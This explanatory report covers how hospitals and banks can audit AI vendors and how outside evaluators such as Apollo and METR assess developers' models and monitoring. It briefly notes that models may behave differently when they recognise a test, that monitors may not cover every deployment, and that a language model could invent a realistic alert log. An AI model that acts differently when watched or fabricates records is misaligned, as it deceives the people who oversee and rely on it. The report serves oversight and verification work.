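Developers have usually decided what outside testers can see. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named five organisations that had tested its models, including the US and UK government institutes. It said outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as release candidates. This answer is useful because a reader can ask the testers what they did.

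The testers may not have seen the riskiest part of the company's work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release miss dangers that arise while a company is still using a model internally. Apollo, which tests models for deception, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. A tester who has only the model can't check these procedures. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it was seeking to become an embedded evaluator, but the Hugging Face incident supports the argument.

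Outsiders can also review a developer's documents. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had tested whether criminals could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, for dangerous uses. It made 17 recommendations. The scope was deliberately narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) judged the evidence reasonably complete and the redactions justified on balance. Such a review lets readers rely on someone who has seen more than the public version, but it is less likely to expose a problem that the developer's own staff never documented.

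In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems. OpenAI then published principles for this work, which include time to fix problems before the evaluators publish their findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but a customer may use the product for a while before hearing of the flaw.

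In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four groups. Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a much larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months, or up to 24 person-months, compared with 18 person-days for the August inquiry.

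In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms Apollo accepted. OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

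An interview is valuable because an engineer may volunteer something the company would not. The rule about employees removes much of that value, since a statement that OpenAI has to confirm first is close to a self-attestation. However, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers could take a refusal into account.

Several researchers said these terms gave less access than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo could speak freely only with staff OpenAI had approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to talk to other staff, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that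 it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Within weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope of the assessment. Apollo's head of research said that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, and they know about the disagreement only because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work publicly. Many private auditors of AI vendors may not have that right.

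### What each method can reveal

The table compares four ways of checking an AI company. The two dollar figures come from actual investigations, and the other costs are rough estimates.

| Method | Concealed weaknesses | Unknown weaknesses | Cost | Who can realistically demand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Only if the company admits them | Rarely, if a question prompts the company to look | Hours of the vendor's time | Any buyer |
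| Document review | Contradictions and suspicious gaps | Mistakes in the company's methods or reasoning | Days or weeks of expert time | Large customers, insurers and regulators |
| Site visit | What staff know and records show | Those visible in records that nobody has studied | $12,500 for a hedge fund report; about $400,000 in computing alone for the August inquiry | Regulators and major investors; others need an invitation |
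| Test with access to the model | Those that affect its behaviour | Those that the test happens to trigger | Days for a product; months for a developer's internal models | Buyers, for a product on trial; few besides regulators, for internal models |

These methods overlap. The August inquiry was closer to a site visit than to a test, because the investigators could study the main model's records but could not run the model. The METR researcher at Anthropic was on site and tested the monitors rather than a model. The hospital can't get that kind of access to an AI developer, but it can easily run the dosing tool on its own past cases, where its pharmacists already know the right dose.

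Whether such a test finds an unknown fault depends on how often the fault occurs. If a fault affects a share p of cases and the hospital runs n randomly chosen cases, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 200 cases, the hospital has an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects one recommendation in 100, but only a 2% chance of seeing one that affects one in 10,000, and a dangerous fault could easily be that rare. Choosing the cases deliberately helps far more than adding a few hundred random ones. For example, if the tool gets half of all doses wrong when a child's weight is missing, ten cases with no weight recorded would almost certainly reveal the fault, but someone has to think to include them.

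Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo lists this as another weakness of testing just before release. It is probably a smaller problem for a dosing tool that processes one patient at a time than for an agent that works for days and can look around its environment, as the agents at OpenAI did.

The hospital's test would also not show how the developer of the underlying model supervises its unreleased systems. The hospital depends on what groups such as METR and Apollo publish about this, and it has no say in which questions they are allowed to investigate.

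## How should an AI questionnaire be designed and its answers tested?

A hospital will learn more from a questionnaire by asking for facts that someone outside the vendor can check, and then checking some of them. The table sets out a procedure for doing this. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on AI vendors, so some steps rest on data from other fields and others on judgement.

| Step | Basis |
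|---|---|
| 1. Match the amount of checking to the harm the product could do | Judgement, in line with official and industry guidance |
| 2. Request facts that an outsider could confirm | Data on investment fraud |
| 3. Word the questions as if problems exist | Experiments on people, none of them AI vendors |
| 4. Compare answers with sources the vendor doesn't control | Data on hedge funds |
| 5. Check every flagged vendor and a random sample of the rest | Arithmetic, and an experiment on pollution audits that included random rechecks |
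| 6. Write the answers into the contract and repeat the checks when the product changes | Judgement |

The Health Sector Coordinating Council sorts AI products into four levels of impact. It rates automated dosing recommendations "high", the second-highest level, because an error could affect many patients. It recommends basic questions for every vendor, more questions for medium- and high-impact products, and a full evaluation of products whose failure could cause death.

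Banks can start from the voluntary AI risk framework for financial services that the US Treasury released in February 2026, developed with more than 100 financial institutions. *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (Braswell, 2026) describes its four parts: a questionnaire about how far a firm has adopted AI, a matrix of 230 controls, a guidebook, and a reference guide with examples of "effective evidence" that a firm has put each control in place. According to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, the matrix sorts the controls by stage of adoption, so a firm can match its effort to how much AI it uses.

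The framework's examples of evidence are its most useful part for a buyer, who can request that evidence instead of a statement that the control exists. The framework gives less guidance on how much a buyer should verify. One control calls for a process for evaluating and selecting outside AI products, and another calls for monitoring the products' risks and whether suppliers keep to their contracts. Judging by Braswell's summary, a bank could do both without checking its vendors' answers.

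A buyer shouldn't turn all 230 controls into questions. With 200 vendors, that would produce 46,000 answers, and checking each for an hour would take one person about 25 years. Ten questions would produce 2,000 answers, or about a year's work.

### Which finance signals carry over?

The table pairs five signals from finance with questions for an AI vendor. The questions are proposals, and only the second column is based on data.

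| Signal in finance | What the data showed | Question for the AI vendor | Who can confirm the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past violations | Predicted later fraud | "What lawsuits, enforcement actions, product withdrawals and serious errors have you had in the past three years, and what did you change after each?" | Courts, regulators, other customers |
| Outside pricing | More common at funds without past problems (72%) than with them (54%), but did not predict survival | "Who scored your latest safety test, and who held the correct answers?" | The tester |
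| Two sources disagree | Little use alone, but a strong warning when the manager had also misrepresented the past | "Which records held by your cloud provider or customers would confirm your figures?" | The cloud provider, customers, the hospital's own logs |
| Refusal to answer | About as common at funds without past problems (13%) as with them (15%), and did not predict failure | "If you can't answer, who can, and what can you show us instead?" | Whoever the vendor names |
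| Change of auditor | Funds with past problems had more often changed a major supplier of any kind (18% against 7%) | "Which auditors and safety testers have you used in the past three years, and why did you change?" | The former auditor or tester |

Questions about past violations have the best support, including in the later data of Dimmock and colleagues. The Health Sector Coordinating Council already suggests that hospitals look into a vendor's earlier model failures, bias incidents and recalls. But a vendor that looks hard for errors will have more to list, so a hospital should worry more about a regulator's action than about many errors the vendor found and fixed itself.

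The percentages for outside pricing, refusals and supplier changes come from Brown and colleagues, who compared funds that had past legal or regulatory problems with funds that had none. This comparison can link habits to past problems but doesn't show that the habits predicted trouble. The result for supplier changes is fairly strong. With other traits held equal, the odds that a fund had a past problem were about 3.6 times as high if it had switched a major supplier in the past three years.

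The finding was not about auditors in particular, so applying it to AI auditors is a judgement. Brown and colleagues suggest that a supplier may have dropped a fund over inconsistent data, but also note that a fund may switch to get better service. The former auditor may know which happened. Many hedge fund auditors wouldn't talk to investigators, so the hospital should not read much into a former auditor's silence.

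A hospital can test for disagreement between sources more directly than for any other signal. Suppose the dosing vendor reports that it monitors every recommendation, but its cloud provider's records show 3 million calls to the model last month and the monitoring log contains only 2 million. The unlogged calls may be harmless tests, so the hospital should let the vendor explain. An unexplained gap is most worrying if the vendor has also hidden a past lawsuit.

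A hospital can also look for AI that a vendor has not declared. The council suggests monitoring network traffic for calls to known AI services. This would expose an AI feature that contacts such a service from the hospital's network, but not one that runs on the vendor's own servers.

### Three weak questions, rewritten

| Weak question | Stronger question |
|---|---|
| "Do you monitor your agents?" | "Where do your agents run, including tests and internal use? What share of their activity do you monitor in each place, and what do you exclude? Please send last month's alerts and what you did about each." |
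| "Do you test your model before release?" | "Which version are we using today? Who tested that version, on how many cases, and how many dangerous doses did it recommend? Please send the failures." |
| "Do you tell customers about significant changes?" | "What have you changed in the past 12 months in the model, its instructions, its data sources or its permissions? After which changes did you not repeat the safety tests?" |

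The stronger questions take for granted that the vendor has something to report. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth*, tested this kind of wording on 101 people at a US business school. Each played a hiring manager and read that junior staff at the firm kept complaining about its culture, even after a lawsuit. The managers would earn an extra $1 if a job candidate accepted their offer. The candidates, who secretly worked for the researchers, used one of three questions:

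| The candidate's question | Managers who admitted the complaints |
|---|---|
| A general one about the firm's current culture | 12% |
| One that assumed no major complaints since the lawsuit | 39% |
| One about how many major complaints there had been since the lawsuit | 100% |

Managers asked the general question talked more about perks such as free coffee and jeans on Fridays. An AI vendor asked a general question about safety can similarly fill its answer with its ethics principles.

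A hospital should expect a rate well below 100%, because the managers in the experiment had just read the facts and were sitting opposite the questioner. The third question also called for a number, which may have mattered as much as the assumption in its wording. In another experiment, 900 people typed answers about their own conduct at work, such as taking a sick day when they were well. None admitted the behaviour when asked a general question, 19% did when the wording implied they hadn't done it, and 28% did when it implied they had. This experiment was closer to filling in a form, but the researchers didn't know how many people had something to admit.

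Minson and colleagues also found that people thought less of someone who asked an assertive question about uncommon behaviour. Assertive wording is therefore better suited to asking about problems that every vendor has, such as missed alerts, than about rare disasters. Warning vendors that the hospital will check some answers may also help. Minson and colleagues cite a study in which people more often admitted that they hadn't voted if they thought someone would verify their answer.

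The next table gives invented replies to the three stronger questions.

| Topic | Good reply | Evasive reply | False reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | "Agents run in the live product, customer trials and our test lab. We monitor everything in the first two and nothing in the lab. Last month's 41 alerts are attached. Three were real." | "We monitor all standard deployments around the clock." | "We monitor everything," although nobody monitors the test lab |
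| Testing | "Outside pharmacists tested version 4.2, which you use now. It recommended 6 dangerous doses in 400 cases, all for children with no recorded weight." | "Our model undergoes rigorous testing and is 98% accurate." | "Outside pharmacists tested version 4.2," although they tested 4.1 |
| Changes | "We made nine changes and didn't repeat the safety tests after two of them. The list is attached." | "We notify customers of all material changes." | "We have changed nothing this year," although the vendor switched models in June |

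When a vendor admits a gap, the hospital should find out whether it matters, for example whether agents in the unmonitored lab can reach a hospital's network. The good replies admit weaknesses, so rejecting every vendor that admits one would punish the most open vendors.

An evasive reply may be true, but a reader can detect it by checking whether it includes each thing the question requested. The evasive reply on monitoring lists no places, exclusions or alerts. A clerk could notice this without knowing anything about AI. Words such as "standard" and "material" need a follow-up question about what they leave out, as with OpenAI's survey answer on monitoring.

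A false reply can look just like a good one, and a language model could invent a realistic alert log, so the hospital has to compare the reply with something else:

- **Monitoring:** Enter a patient who weighs 700 kilograms in the vendor's trial system, without warning, and ask the next day to see the alert.
- **Testing:** Call the tester and confirm the version number and date.
- **Changes:** Run the same 50 cases every month and compare the results. Some models give varying answers even when nothing has changed, so the hospital first needs to repeat the cases a few times to learn how much variation is normal.

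A short interview is another useful check. Auditors who follow the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* confirm who is responsible for oversight and look for records of what the company did about past findings. The hospital could pick one of the three real alerts and spend 20 minutes interviewing the engineer who dealt with it.

### Screening 200 vendors

Suppose a group of hospitals screens 200 vendors, 20 of which are unsafe. Its reviewers flag 29% of the unsafe vendors and 5% of the safe ones. Dimmock and Gerken reported these rates for investment fraud. Nobody has measured them for AI, and the number of unsafe vendors is invented.

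- Unsafe vendors flagged: 20 × 0.29 ≈ 6
- Safe vendors flagged: 180 × 0.05 = 9
- Unsafe vendors missed: 20 − 6 = 14

In this example, about 39% of the flagged vendors are unsafe. In the fraud study, only about 5% of the flags were correct, mainly because fraud was about ten times rarer than unsafe vendors are here.

The hospitals then investigate all 15 flagged vendors, plus 30 of the other 185 chosen at random. Since 14 of those 185 are unsafe, they should expect to find

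30 × 14 / 185 ≈ 2.3

more unsafe vendors. The chance of finding at least one is about 92%.

| Plan | Vendors investigated | Unsafe vendors found |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged vendors | 15 | About 6 |
| Random sample of the rest | 30 | About 2 |
| Both | 45 | About 8 |
| Random sample with no questionnaire | 45 | 4 or 5 |

With the questionnaire, the hospitals find nearly twice as many unsafe vendors for the same amount of work, but they still miss about 12. These figures also depend on the optimistic assumption that every investigation reaches the right conclusion.

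Investigating a flagged vendor is about five times as likely to uncover a problem as investigating a random one, but the hospitals need random checks to estimate how many unsafe vendors have passed. Random checks also give every vendor a reason to answer carefully, since any of them might be next. The hospitals should choose vendors for these checks by lot and keep the names secret until each check begins.

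One round of 30 checks gives only a rough estimate. If the hospitals find 2 unsafe vendors, the best guess is that 12 of the 185 are unsafe, but the true number could plausibly be from 2 to about 40. After ten such rounds with similar results, the hospitals could estimate that between about 4% and 10% of vendors are unsafe.

The 29% sensitivity is probably an overestimate for AI, because the hospitals have no record of unsafe vendors to fit a model to. For investment firms with no past violations, which many young AI vendors resemble, the sensitivity was 13%. At that rate, 45 investigations would find about 6 unsafe vendors, not many more than without a questionnaire.

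Before reading any answers, the hospitals should also set a rule for when to flag a vendor. They might flag any vendor that has faced a relevant enforcement action, can't name an outsider who tested the current version, or can't explain a conflict between two sources. This rule is a judgement call, but the random checks would show over time whether it works.

### Rechecks, warranties and audit rights

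An answer about one version of the dosing tool is weak evidence about the next. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers sample contract terms that address updates. Under these terms, the vendor gives 30 days' notice of planned updates and lets the hospital try them in a test environment first. The hospital can delay or reject an update, and the vendor helps it return to the old version if the new one performs worse. The vendor must also retest the model after any update or retraining, after reports of clinical problems, and at least once a year for high-impact products.

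These terms are sensible, but most depend on the vendor announcing the change. The vendor may not know about a change if the developer of the underlying model updates it without notice. The contract should therefore require the vendor to use a fixed version of that model where the developer offers one, and to treat any switch as an update. The hospital should also keep its own set of difficult cases and run them after every update. If it keeps some cases secret, the vendor can't tune the product to pass those.

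Large changes may justify a new outside audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommends an independent assessment at least once a year, and the control it covers also calls for audits in response to significant changes.

A warranty makes the vendor's answers contractual promises. The hospital could attach the completed questionnaire to the contract with a clause such as "These answers are true and complete today, and we will tell you within five working days if any of them stops being true." The notice requirement matters most because it covers later changes to the model.

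How much a warranty protects the hospital depends on the remedy for breaching it. The council's sample terms cap the vendor's liability, with exceptions that include gross negligence, wilful misconduct and privacy violations. A careless but honest mistake about safety testing could fall under the cap, so the hospital may want to add false answers to the exceptions. The hospital should also have the right to cancel the contract and get its money back, since a small vendor may be unable to pay for a serious injury.

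Audit rights let the hospital check whether the vendor's promises are true before anyone gets hurt. Under the council's sample clause, the hospital can inspect the vendor's systems and records with 30 days' notice, and the vendor has 30 days to fix any problems. That much notice is reasonable for a visit, but it gives the vendor time to fix or hide problems beforehand. The hospital could add a right to see particular records within two working days, such as the alerts from a date it picks. If it hires an outside auditor, it should choose the auditor itself, because pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly when the plants didn't choose or pay them.

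### What a small buyer can do

A rural hospital can't investigate 45 vendors, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council advises small organisations to concentrate on the basic questions. They can still get many of the benefits of deeper checks by sharing them. If each investigation takes two working days, 45 vendors take 90 days, or 9 days per hospital if ten hospitals divide the work. There is a precedent in finance. Brown and colleagues note that when one investor had ordered a report on a hedge fund, other clients could pay to see it.

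The council's sample contract treats security assessments and performance benchmarks as confidential, so a hospital that copies this clause may be unable to tell neighbouring hospitals that the dosing tool failed a test. It should negotiate an exception for sharing results with other hospitals that accept the same duty of confidentiality, or the hospitals could commission the test jointly.

A shared review can also spread a mistake to every member, just as the SEC's examinations falsely reassured some of Madoff's clients. Each shared report should state which version the reviewers tested, when they tested it, and which answers they checked or accepted without checking. Members should still test the product on a few of their own cases, because the same product can perform differently at different hospitals, as Epic's sepsis model did.

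The group should record what goes wrong with each product after purchase. With enough cases, it could find out which answers predict trouble, as Dimmock and Gerken did for fraud. No hospital will ever have enough incidents to do this alone.

### Cost, confidentiality and powerful vendors

Vendors and buyers may rightly object that all this costs too much for a tool that schedules meetings. A hospital should ask only a few basic questions about such a tool. For a dosing tool, the hospital can free up time for much of the checking by dropping questions whose answers nobody uses. A vendor that spends a day filling in 250 boxes could spend that day finding last month's alerts instead. Once pharmacists have written test cases, reusing them takes little work.

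Confidentiality is a more serious objection. Alert logs may contain other hospitals' patient data, and a list of unmonitored systems would help an attacker. The vendor can remove patient details and show the records on a screen without handing over a copy. It could also let an outside auditor see everything under a confidentiality agreement, which the council's sample contract allows. The hospital gets less detail this way, but it still learns whether the records exist and match the vendor's answer. A vendor that rejects all of these options has some reason beyond protecting patient data.

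Some vendors are powerful enough to ignore a buyer's questions. A single hospital, for example, can't make a large AI developer explain how it monitors its internal agents, and may have no other supplier. Joining other buyers gives it more leverage. Official guidance may also help. According to ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026), the Treasury's framework is likely to become an important reference in contract negotiations, even though it creates no new legal duties. A bank's request for evidence is harder to dismiss if it comes from the framework's reference guide than if it comes from the bank's own list.

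If the vendor still won't answer, the hospital can test the product itself, which needs much less cooperation, and limit what the product can do. It could stop the dosing tool from changing orders and have a pharmacist confirm every dose. The pharmacist's check protects patients only if the pharmacist has time to work out the dose independently and doesn't simply click "accept".
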